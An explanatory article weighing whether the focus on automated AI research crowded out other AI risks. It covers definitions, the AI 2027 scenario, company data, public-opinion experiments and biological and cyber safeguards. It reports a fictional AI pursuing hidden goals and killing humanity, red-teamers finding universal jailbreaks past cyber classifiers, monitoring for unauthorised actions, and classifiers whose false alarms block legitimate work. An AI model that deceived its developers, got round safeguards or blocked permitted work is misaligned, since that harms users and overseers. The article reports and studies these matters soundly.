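# Did the focus on automated AI research crowd out other AI risks?

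## What is the focus on automated AI research, and what would count as crowding out?

Automated AI research, also called automated AI research and development (R&D) or AI R&D automation, is the use of AI systems to do some or all of the work of AI researchers and engineers. Between 2024 and 2026 it became the central concern in much of the planning that companies, governments and charities do to prevent serious harm from AI. Critics argue that this focus drew attention, money and people away from other dangers, including biological weapons, cyberattacks, mass persuasion, the slow loss of human influence over institutions, seizures of power, and harms that AI systems already cause. Economists call this kind of effect crowding out, meaning that one use of a resource leaves less for another use than it would otherwise have had.

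### The basic terms

Most of the automation of AI research so far is partial. The *Technical primer* published in November 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes AI agents, systems that carry out many-step tasks on a computer, at work inside AI companies. The agents write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Such automation can lead to recursive self-improvement, a loop in which a more capable system does more research, and that research produces a still more capable system.

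Organisations define recursive self-improvement differently. AISI applies the term to full automation, without human intervention. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses it similarly in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) to mean a system that autonomously designs and develops its own successor, which the company said it had not yet achieved. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defined it more loosely in *Research acceleration* (2026) as the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI. Recursive self-improvement is already happening by OpenAI's definition but not by Anthropic's, so an announcement that it "has begun" means little unless the speaker defines the term.

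An intelligence explosion is a very fast rise in AI capability that might happen if AI systems help build better AI systems in a repeating loop. Takeoff is the period when AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Forecasters call it fast if it takes months and slow if it takes many years. The loop can exist without causing an explosion, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last, and experiments need chips and electricity as well as ideas.

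### How the subject became central

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 2023), a plan for testing models for dangerous abilities, was an early company policy to address the danger of self-improving AI. It tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. Model autonomy covered AI research, along with a model's ability to copy itself and survive outside the company's control. The abilities OpenAI rated "critical", its highest level of concern, included doing AI research with no human help, such as finding and confirming a way to double how efficiently a model uses computing power. OpenAI wrote that such a model "could set off an intelligence explosion", with gains too quick for people to anticipate or react to.

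At that time, self-improvement was one part of one category. It became one of three categories in April 2025, in a new version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its first model for outside users to meet the "High" threshold for self-improvement, according to the company's safety documentation as reported by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

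The best-known account of how an intelligence explosion might go, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), also appeared in April 2025. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that trains its models above all to speed up AI research, month by month. *AI 2027* measures the speedup with an "AI R&D progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that the company makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would have made in 1.5 weeks without it. The multiplier covers only progress from better algorithms, which *AI 2027* assumes is about half of all AI progress. The rest comes from more computing power. In the story, the multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027. The summary chart puts it at 4 once AI outperforms human programmers, 25 once it outperforms human AI researchers, and 2,000 for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable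 than any person.

Even with a high multiplier, progress can plateau. In the paper's example, the computing cost of training a model of fixed ability halves every year under ordinary human research. With a multiplier of 100, it would halve every 3.65 days. But if human researchers would have run out of improvements after five to ten years, automated researchers would run out after 18.25 to 36.5 days. The cost would halve five to ten times within weeks, then level off.

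*AI 2027* has two endings. In one, the AI company OpenBrain races on, and its AI pursues hidden goals and eventually kills all humans with a bioweapon. In the other, the company slows down and builds a superintelligence that serves a small committee of company leaders and government officials, who gain power over everyone else. *AI 2027* presents the story as one of many possible futures. The team considered 2027 the single most likely year, but its median dates were somewhat later. The lead author's median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a blog post by one of the co-authors. In January 2026 the team postponed its forecast for autonomous coding to the early 2030s and for superintelligence to 2034, according to Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*.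 That revision predates most of the figures that AI companies have published about their own research.

By early 2026, every leading American laboratory openly aimed to automate AI research, according to Hyperdimensional's essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*. The essay left open whether this would bring the familiar kind of progress, only faster, or change the nature of AI itself. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reported that experts at a July 2025 workshop had also disagreed about how far the automation could go.

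In 2026 the companies began to publish figures on their own use of AI. Anthropic stated that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025, but warned that lines of code measure quantity better than quality. By another Anthropic measure, Claude did most of the work, under human supervision, in 26% of the company's research tasks in August, up from less than 1% in February. AISI relayed this measure to the UK prime minister in a letter (Inc. Russia, 2026). OpenAI estimated that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI cautioned that part of the overall rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate (Infobae, 2026).

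Nearly all of these are companies' measurements of themselves. The main outside check came from METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities. After 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Luisa Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. By then, executives' claims went well beyond the measurements. In the summer of 2026, the heads of OpenAI and xAI publicly declared that the "singularity", the moment when machines begin to speed up their own evolution, had arrived. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* noted alongside these declarations that humans still chose the research goals and checked the results.

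### The reason for the focus, and the other risks

Faster AI research would bring every other danger from AI sooner and leave companies, governments and the public less time to respond.

Proponents such as Tom Davidson, a researcher at the non-profit Forethought, argue that automated AI research makes other risks worse, so work on it is partly work on them. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* applied this argument to job losses, authoritarian misuse and AI systems with goals of their own, and AISI applied it to cyber and biological misuse. Critics see this work as competing with work on the other risks for money and staff. The same grant can help reduce those risks and still take funding from work that addresses them directly.

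The main rivals for attention are these risk pathways, or distinct routes to serious harm:

- Biological and chemical misuse: AI helps someone to make or use a weapon that would otherwise have been beyond them.
- Cyber misuse: AI finds flaws in software, or carries out attacks on computer systems, for a criminal or a state.
- Persuasion: AI changes what people believe or do, at a scale and price that no human campaign could match.
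- Gradual disempowerment: people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them there, without any sudden takeover.
- Power concentration: a small group uses AI to gain control over a state or a society.
- Harms already occurring: fraud, discrimination, fake intimate images and other injuries from systems now in use.

Loss of control over an AI system is also a pathway, but most writers tie it closely to automated research. Anthropic, for instance, warned that small flaws in a model's behaviour could compound as models build their successors.

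### Four things that "crowding out" can mean

The simplest version of the charge is that resources for other risks fell. Budgets, staff lists or counts of safety tests could support it, provided that they use the same categories at both dates and that budgets are adjusted for inflation. A company dropping a risk category from its testing policy also counts. OpenAI's 2023 policy had four categories, including persuasion. The April 2025 version had three, with persuasion removed and self-improvement promoted to a category of its own. The timing suggests a link, but to establish one, someone would have to show that OpenAI dropped persuasion to make room for self-improvement, or moved its persuasion testers to self-improvement.

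Critics may instead mean that the share going to other risks fell while the total grew. To support this, they need figures for the whole field's spending or headcount, broken down by risk, at two or more dates. The breakdown is the weak point, because it depends on how projects are labeled. A test of whether a model can break into a server is evidence about cybercrime and also about whether the model could escape its developer. In *AI 2027*, the training that teaches OpenBrain's model to code also makes it a good hacker. A funder who relabels such projects changes the shares without moving any money. Even a real fall in share need not be a mistake, because the next dollar or person may have done more good elsewhere.

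A third possibility is that work on other risks grew, but less than it would have without the focus on automated research. This is what economists mean by crowding out, and it is the hardest version to test because nobody can observe what would have happened without the focus. The evidence has to be indirect, such as a funder's record of rejecting good biosecurity proposals in favour of proposals on automated research, or specialists who said they changed fields because of the focus. Stronger evidence would come from comparing similar organisations, if only some took up the focus and their spending on other risks had followed similar trends beforehand. Evidence against crowding out would be donors and recruits who came into AI safety because of the prospect of an intelligence explosion and then funded or did work on biological or cyber misuse.

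In the last version, people consider other risks only as parts of an intelligence-explosion story. Budget figures can't show whether this is happening. *AI 2027* is a clear example. In that scenario, a superintelligence that already controls a robot economy uses a bioweapon. That AI also uses persuasion to win wider deployment, and power concentrates in the hands of whoever commands the superintelligence. The scenario briefly mentions that terrorists might use a current model to design a pathogen, but treats this as a side effect of training a model to do research. The team's planning exercise, described on the AI 2027 website, also begins after a company has built a superhuman coder. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have taken part, as have congressional staffers.

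One scenario cannot show a habit across a whole field, and a story about an intelligence explosion will naturally include other events as part of it. A fair test would take a broad sample of research agendas, grants and safety tests, remove the assumption of a research speed-up from each, and see which dangers still make sense. Anthropic's essay gives a mixed result. Mass surveillance and personalised manipulation appear in its second imagined future, in which AI makes research ever more efficient. But cyber defence still faces serious problems in its first future, in which progress stalls, because one existing model had found more than ten thousand severe software vulnerabilities within weeks, faster than people could repair them.

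### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a funder's annual budget for AI risks grows from 100 to 300, and the part for biosecurity (preventing and defending against biological threats) grows from 20 to 30. Biosecurity's funding has risen by half, so the claim that its resources fell is false, but the claim that its share fell is true because it dropped from 20% to 10%.

Whether biosecurity received less because of the focus on automated research depends on how large the budget would have been without that focus, assuming biosecurity would have kept its 20% share. That budget figure doesn't appear in any accounts.

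| Budget without the focus | Biosecurity's 20% | Biosecurity's actual money | Effect of the focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 60 | 30 | 30 less |
| 150 | 30 | 30 | none |
| 100 | 20 | 30 | 10 more |

Biosecurity would have received the same 30 if the total budget without the worry about an intelligence explosion had been 150, because its earlier share was 20%. If that worry brought in most of the new money, biosecurity gained from it even though its share halved. If the money was coming anyway, biosecurity lost half of what it could have had. The funder's published figures would be the same in both cases.

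The total for biosecurity can also hide a change in the kind of work being funded. Suppose that the original 20 all paid for research on how existing models might help human attackers. Of the later 30, 25 pays for research on pathogens that a future superintelligence might design, and 5 for the original subject. Funding for research on misuse by people has then fallen by three quarters, even though the biosecurity total has grown by half.

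## Does concern about runaway AI draw attention from harms happening now?

The oldest form of this criticism is about superintelligence in general. Critics argue that talk of machines escaping human control diverts politicians, journalists and researchers from biased decisions, surveillance, poor working conditions, misinformation and chatbots that harm vulnerable users. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) traces such worries back to at least 2016. At that time, AI companies had not yet begun to automate their own research.

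The charge that concern about runaway AI distracts from present harms became prominent in 2023. That May, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A *Nature* editorial soon urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. In Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Blake Richards and three co-authors argued that people and institutions have finite attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it, so one vivid danger can dominate public debate.

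### The critics' case

AlgorithmWatch (2025), a European non-profit that studies how automated systems affect people's rights, made this charge directly against writing about an intelligence explosion. It accepts that AI poses long-term risks but objects to policy that focuses solely on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with general mental abilities like a person's.

The organisation's position paper, Müller and Spielkamp's *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, criticises *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the amount of mental work AI models can do grows more than twentyfold each year. They think that in many cases it makes sense to focus on making a superintelligence safe and then rely on it to solve humanity's other problems, but they warn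 that some problems will arrive before it can help.

Müller and Spielkamp object that this treats superintelligence as a given. Once people accept that it is coming, they argue about how to control it and stop asking whether anyone should build it, and under what limits. The promised solutions might also come too late. For instance, AI might help develop fusion power but still leave communities short of the water that data centres use. MacAskill and Moorhouse's list of challenges includes AI-enabled autocracy, new weapons and a race for resources in space, but not environmental damage. So writers on the intelligence explosion do consider risks other than loss of control, but they choose those risks with the explosion in mind.

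The position paper also criticizes comparing risks by counting all the future generations who might otherwise live. Under this method, even a 1% chance of extinction outweighs any harm that affects only people today. Müller and Spielkamp argue that anyone who uses it can never treat discrimination as comparably important. Work on present and future risks could inform each other, but this method always gives future risks priority.

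That is a serious objection to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions. It is weaker against someone who expects an intelligence explosion within a few years, because most of the people at risk are already alive. That person can justify their concern without counting future generations, so the disagreement is about how likely the explosion is and how soon it might come.

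Müller and Spielkamp argue that resources go to those who take the long-term view, citing $336 million that Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, directed to AI safety research. They also note that in 2022 an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed a fellow in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy. These examples show that the long-term side received money and access to government, but not that groups working on present harms lost either.

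*Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the American research institute Brookings, bases its case more on timing. It argues that money and researchers' time are limited and AGI is remote, so policymakers should spend most of their effort on urgent harms and return to extinction risk later. In support, it cites a survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence. It also discusses *AI 2027*, which relies on recursive self-improvement, and finds "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents could soon do research even at the level of a human technician.

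That last claim dates from July 2025, and Anthropic's own figures on Claude's share of its research have since made it outdated. This doesn't make present harms any less urgent, but it greatly weakens one part of Brookings's case for postponement, its conclusion that there was "plenty of time" to deal with superintelligence.

Critics from AI ethics research are more suspicious of the companies' motives. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, argues that company heads market their products as superintelligent when they should be discussing faulty and unreliable systems. She says they also lobby to police themselves and avoid liability under existing laws. Gebru calls this regulatory capture, which means an industry gains control over the rules that should restrain it.

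The linguist Emily Bender complains in Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that news coverage treats people in the industry as authorities and everyone else as sceptics. Critics of present harms could therefore lose airtime and influence even if the public cared about those harms as much as ever.

The charge returned in September 2026, when the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. She argued that, whatever the executives believed, talk of extinction gave them a convenient way to avoid addressing known harms.

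Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, responded to the suspicion that AI companies spread fear of extinction to escape regulation by pointing to a bill planned by two left-wing members of Congress, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI research until the US has a strict safety regime. Spreading fear to escape regulation would be a large risk for companies if it led to laws like this.

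### An experiment on public concern

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about catastrophic risk makes people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, balanced for gender and political ideology. Study 1, in February, had 3,000 participants in the US. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 in the US and 1,500 in the UK, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 in the US. No one took part in more than one study.

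One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read about immediate dangers, and a third about benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi took real news items and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in the answers would come from the content, not the writing.

Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, the likelihood of those outcomes within ten years, and the impact if they occurred. Study 1 covered capability, Study 2 covered likelihood and impact, and Study 3 covered all three. The table shows the effect of reading the existential-risk headlines.

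| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect in points | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
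| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of finding a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually call a value below 0.05 statistically significant. The adjustment matters because a researcher who tests many hypotheses will find some large differences by chance. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance.

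The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Six of the seven results on immediate harms also rose, but only one of those rises was significant after adjustment. The seventh fell. In Study 2, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed significance. Study 3 did not reproduce this drop. It had more participants, and each person rated every statement rather than one randomly chosen statement per category, as in Studies 1 and 2. A small loss of concern on some measures remains possible, but the experiments don't consistently show one.

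Participants in Study 3 also thought that immediate harms were more likely than existential ones and that AI was more capable of causing them. They rated the impact of both kinds of harm about equally. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi concluded that public debate should not be "either-or".

The experiments measured what people thought after reading five short texts. Years of news coverage could have a different effect. People can also report more worry about every risk at once on a rating scale, whereas a legislator with limited time has to leave some out. Hoes and Gilardi did not study budgets, staff or legislative time, and they tested stories about existential risk in general, so their results cannot isolate the effect of concern about automated AI research. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026)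 likewise treats the finding as evidence about individuals that does not settle questions about funding, expertise or regulators' attention.

### Which warnings move people to act

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a message test from late 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) had 1,063 people in the US choose which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The team included staff of the Seismic Foundation and the Centre for Future Generations. They say extinction warnings first moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

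The test used 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average. Messages about children also scored well, and their scores varied least. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, but it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Mental health might have scored better with different wording, because one message about an AI therapist lowered its average.

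Picking a message in a survey is much easier than contacting a politician, and 18 messages are a small sample of what a campaign might say. The test also took place almost a year before the warnings of September 2026, which may have changed how people respond. It did not measure whether hearing about extinction lowers concern for jobs or children. Still, the results make it hard to believe that extinction dominated the American public's view of AI by 2025.

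The same team had surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025. Some 57% worried about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. But people ranked AI itself as a less important problem than war, climate change or unemployment. Campaigners on AI's present harms and those on extinction may therefore lose more public attention to other subjects than to each other.

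Trippenbach and colleagues hope that action on everyday harms will help with catastrophic ones. Public anger over suicides linked to chatbots, for example, could lead to compulsory safety testing, independent audits and whistleblower protection, which would also be useful against more dangerous systems. They accept that politicians might stop at age limits or symbolic bans, which would do little about a company automating its own research.

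### Do worries about AI compete or reinforce each other?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks people should normally assume that claims of distraction are false. He argues that telling someone about a new danger from AI rarely makes them less afraid of the dangers they already knew about, and if anything makes them more afraid. He also argues that most measures against present harms either help with existential risk or make no difference to it. He thinks the focus on present harms has hurt work on existential risk more than the reverse, because hostility to AI ethics turned many American officials against the word "safety" and made them slower to listen to warnings about extinction.

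Mowshowitz allows for exceptions. A fixed budget forces a choice, and some quick fixes for present systems would not work on more capable ones. Politicians who hear five arguments may attack the weakest and ignore the other four. Most of the exceptions he lists involve people who control money or votes. He called Hoes and Gilardi's result "rather definitive", which is fair for the opinions they measured but too strong for his wider argument.

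Arvind Narayanan co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay that compares AI to electricity and the internet. He once accepted the argument that concern about runaway AI distracts from present harms, but has since said he was wrong. He thinks the evidence doesn't support a distracting effect on either individual opinion or the coalitions that influence policy. He argues that since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, advocates of AI safety and AI ethics have often benefited from each other's work, even though they have been unwilling to cooperate.

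Apart from surveys, the closest thing to a test of whether concern about extinction drew attention and resources from other AI harms is Grunewald's 2023 analysis. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) draws on it. Grunewald looked at policy, web searches, social media followers and grants after extinction became front-page news in spring 2023. Searches for most AI ethics researchers and organisations held steady or rose. In a statistical model of the search data, interest in existential risk had no clear effect on interest in most other topics. It was associated with less interest in copyright and more in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI.

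The Ford Foundation also gave more per year in 2023 than in 2021 to two groups working on present harms. Its grants to the Algorithmic Justice League rose from about $114,000 a year in 2021 to about $443,000 a year in August 2023, and its annual funding for Gebru's institute also increased. Grunewald considered each piece of evidence weak, because the search model assumed that no hidden cause affected both kinds of interest, and because foundations may take many months to change their priorities. The figures show that funding for present harms did not collapse in 2023, but they cannot show how much it would have grown without the fear of extinction.

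Swoboda and colleagues broke the distraction argument into steps. In their version, talk of existential risk attracts investment, lets executives dominate policy debates while arguing for self-regulation, helps companies frame the discussion around the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that do not exist. If such talk has these effects, it distracts from present harms.

Swoboda and colleagues found little support for most of this. The popularity of ChatGPT explains the rise in investment more simply, and executives in the tobacco and energy industries also had great influence over policy, usually while playing risks down. Even if the four effects were real, they add, attention to one risk does not always reduce attention to another. They concede some trade-offs. A regulator worried about present harms might prioritize removing biased and toxic material from training data,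 which would be ineffective on some accounts of existential risk. One author works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, and the paper's evidence on legislation stops in 2024.

### Specialists and officials

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are strong enough to reject the claim that warnings of extinction generally make the public stop caring about present harms. Nobody in this debate has run a comparable test on the people who award grants, choose research topics or set a parliament's agenda.

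Relations between AI ethics and AI safety specialists are bad. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, recalls that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson joined OpenAI for a year and learned that the two communities "despise each other". According to O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, young researchers follow money and prestige into careers on superintelligence instead of present harms. This could happen even if every voter cared more about bias than about extinction. Testing the claim would require career records, including those of people who considered one field and entered the other.

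Both sides cite Biden's executive order as evidence of where officials directed their attention. Swoboda and colleagues note that it dealt with bias, disinformation, fraud and job losses. O'Sullivan accepts that it mentioned such harms, but objects that its strongest requirements applied to developers of very large models. Both descriptions can be true, so the range of subjects a document covers is weak evidence of which ones received the most effort.

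Officials' interest in existential risk has also risen and fallen. Three of the four discussions of risk at the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 covered subjects related to it. By the 2025 Paris summit, policymakers had moved away from the subject, according to Brookings. In late 2026, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported that Arizona congresswoman Yassamin Ansari wanted Congress to make reining in the leading AI companies and banning superintelligence its "top priority". If Congress does so, researchers could compare the hearings, bills and staff time it gives to fraud, surveillance and workers' rights before and after.

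## Did work on biological and cyber misuse lose ground?

AI companies leave a clearer record of their priorities than legislators do. With each major model, they publish which dangers they tested for and which safeguards they activated, so outsiders can check whether biological weapons and cyberattacks stopped being priorities as interest in automated AI research grew.

Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that a focus on artificial general intelligence can lead people to ignore more immediate threats. An expert who wants to develop a new biological weapon needs only a model that is good at biology, and damaging cyberattacks don't require general intelligence either. Models are far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others, so Transformer expects the first society-wide dangers to come from systems superhuman in one dangerous field and mediocre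 elsewhere.

Events have followed roughly that order, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not ignore the danger. Between May 2025 and September 2026, they moved to a higher level of protection against biological or cyber misuse four times. In November 2026, OpenAI declared its first such move for self-improvement in a model available to outside users.

| Date | Model | Level the company applied | Did the company conclude that the model met the threshold? |
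|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | No, but it could not rule this out |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High, biological and chemical | No, it lacked definitive evidence |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High, cybersecurity | No, but it could not rule this out |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical, cybersecurity | Yes |
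| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | High, AI self-improvement | Yes, by Zvi Mowshowitz's account of its documentation |

### Why the companies raised their safeguards

Anthropic grades its protections by AI Safety Level (ASL), and until May 2025 it released every model under ASL-2. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains why Claude Opus 4 was the first model released under ASL-3. Anthropic requires ASL-3 once a model can significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education obtain, make or use weapons of mass destruction. Opus 4 did clearly better than the previous model on some test tasks related to such weapons, and some outside testers thought it performed differently in kind from any model they had tried.

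Anthropic had not yet decided whether Opus 4 had reached the threshold that required the protections. It applied them anyway, partly to have them ready before it needed them and partly to start finding their faults. Anthropic kept Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model from the same generation, at ASL-2.

OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, which browses the web, runs code and works through long tasks. It treated the agent as "High" in biology, which the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) defines as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this and described its decision as precautionary. It then treated GPT-5's reasoning model the same way. On tests of AI self-improvement, ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models.

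For cybersecurity, "High" means that a model removes existing limits on the scale of attacks, for example by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three tests for this: solving professional hacking challenges, consistently exploiting flaws in web applications, and carrying out a complete attack on a simulated network. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, but it solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios that Irregular, an outside security company, gave it.

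OpenAI ruled out "High" in self-improvement for the same model. That threshold requires the ability of a capable mid-career research engineer. One test used 20 problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day, and GPT-5.3-Codex diagnosed slightly fewer of them than its predecessor.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out "Critical" cyber ability in GPT-6 Astra. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by 1 September OpenAI had concluded that the model met the threshold, so it no longer had to rely on precaution. A model meets the threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from a general instruction. In expert-led tests,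 Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them to run commands on the computer running it.

Giving a beginner meaningful help is an easier threshold to reach than matching a mid-career engineer, so the order in the table partly reflects where the companies set their thresholds. The companies took four steps on misuse and one on self-improvement, but that doesn't show they worked harder on misuse. It does show that concern about automated research did not stop them from building expensive protections against biological and cyber misuse, often on incomplete evidence.

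### What the safeguards consist of

Most of the protection while people use a model comes from classifiers, which are AI models that read users' requests and the main model's answers and block dangerous material. For Opus 4, Anthropic wrote descriptions of prohibited uses, harmless uses, and legitimate uses that come close to weapons work, generated artificial examples of each, and trained the classifiers on them. At launch, these classifiers covered only biological weapons.

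The classifiers are not designed to hide every dangerous fact. Experts told Anthropic that AI could contribute most to weapons projects by helping repeatedly over a long process. An attacker would therefore need a universal jailbreak, a way of writing prompts that reliably gets past a system's protections. Anthropic pays outside researchers to find and report these jailbreaks. When one is found, Anthropic can use an AI model to generate many similar attacks and train the classifiers against them, which it expects to take days or weeks.

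OpenAI screened biology content in ChatGPT agent in two stages. A fast classifier picked out anything related to biology, and a slower reasoning model then checked whether it was safe to show. The company also scanned conversations and had experts review suspicious cases so that it could ban people trying to create a biological threat. It built a similar two-stage system for cybersecurity in 2026.

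Some people have good reasons to ask dangerous questions. Vaccine researchers may need details that would also help an attacker, and security teams have to find software flaws before they can fix them. Both companies therefore vet certain users and give them wider access. OpenAI began a trial of such access for defenders on the day it released GPT-5.3-Codex (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). Users who often relied on the riskier functions had to prove their identity to keep them. For Astra, OpenAI first opened advanced cyber work to a small group of testers and planned to admit more defenders later.

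None of this helps if someone steals the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and runs a copy on other computers. Anthropic reported more than 100 security controls under ASL-3. Employees who need the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and their permission expires. Anthropic also began to limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Because the files are very large, the company hopes these limits will eventually make copying them slow enough for staff to notice a theft.

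ASL-3 security does not aim to stop state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, or sophisticated insiders. Outsiders also have few ways to check such controls. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, praised OpenAI's precaution and its use of outside testers in *Risky Business*. But *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical blog post on the same release, complained that OpenAI had not said whether it had put its own "High" security controls in place. The post added that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim that it had.

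The classifiers are imperfect too. Before launching GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had testers spend 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks to get past its cyber monitor. They found six that worked on all the test requests and 14 that worked on most. OpenAI judged its other protections strong enough to go ahead and promised to fix the weaknesses.

### What the safeguards cost

Users are among those harmed when a safeguard blocks legitimate work. A monitor's recall is the share of dangerous material that it catches, and its precision is the share of its alarms that are correct.

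| Monitor | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, biology | 83.8% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, cyber, users' requests | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, cyber, the model's answers | 88.8% | 24.1% |

In the last row, about three out of four alarms were false. OpenAI chose difficult examples for these tests, so false alarms should be less common in ordinary use. But it accepted more false alarms so that it would miss fewer real threats.

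The friction increased with Astra. OpenAI warned that its safeguards could interrupt legitimate tasks, even ones unrelated to cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that ChatGPT users might have to review the action the system had flagged, but that tasks run by software connected directly to the model would stop. These interruptions may slow defenders while attackers turn to a model with weaker protections.

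The companies also spend computing power and staff time on safeguards. Anthropic expected its classifiers to add a moderate amount to the computing cost of each answer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the computing cost of monitoring Astra for unauthorised actions as "significant". Staff time is harder to trace. In May 2025, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked in security and related jobs, near the bottom of the 5 to 10% that its policy had anticipated. Those employees protect the weights from every kind of thief, including one who wants a model that can do AI research, so their work can't be counted as work on misuse alone.

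Delay was probably OpenAI's biggest sacrifice. During the summer of 2026 it postponed parts of Astra's development and release, paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, and held back a large training run until 28 August. Competition gives companies strong reasons to avoid such delays, so they are better evidence of priorities than a policy document.

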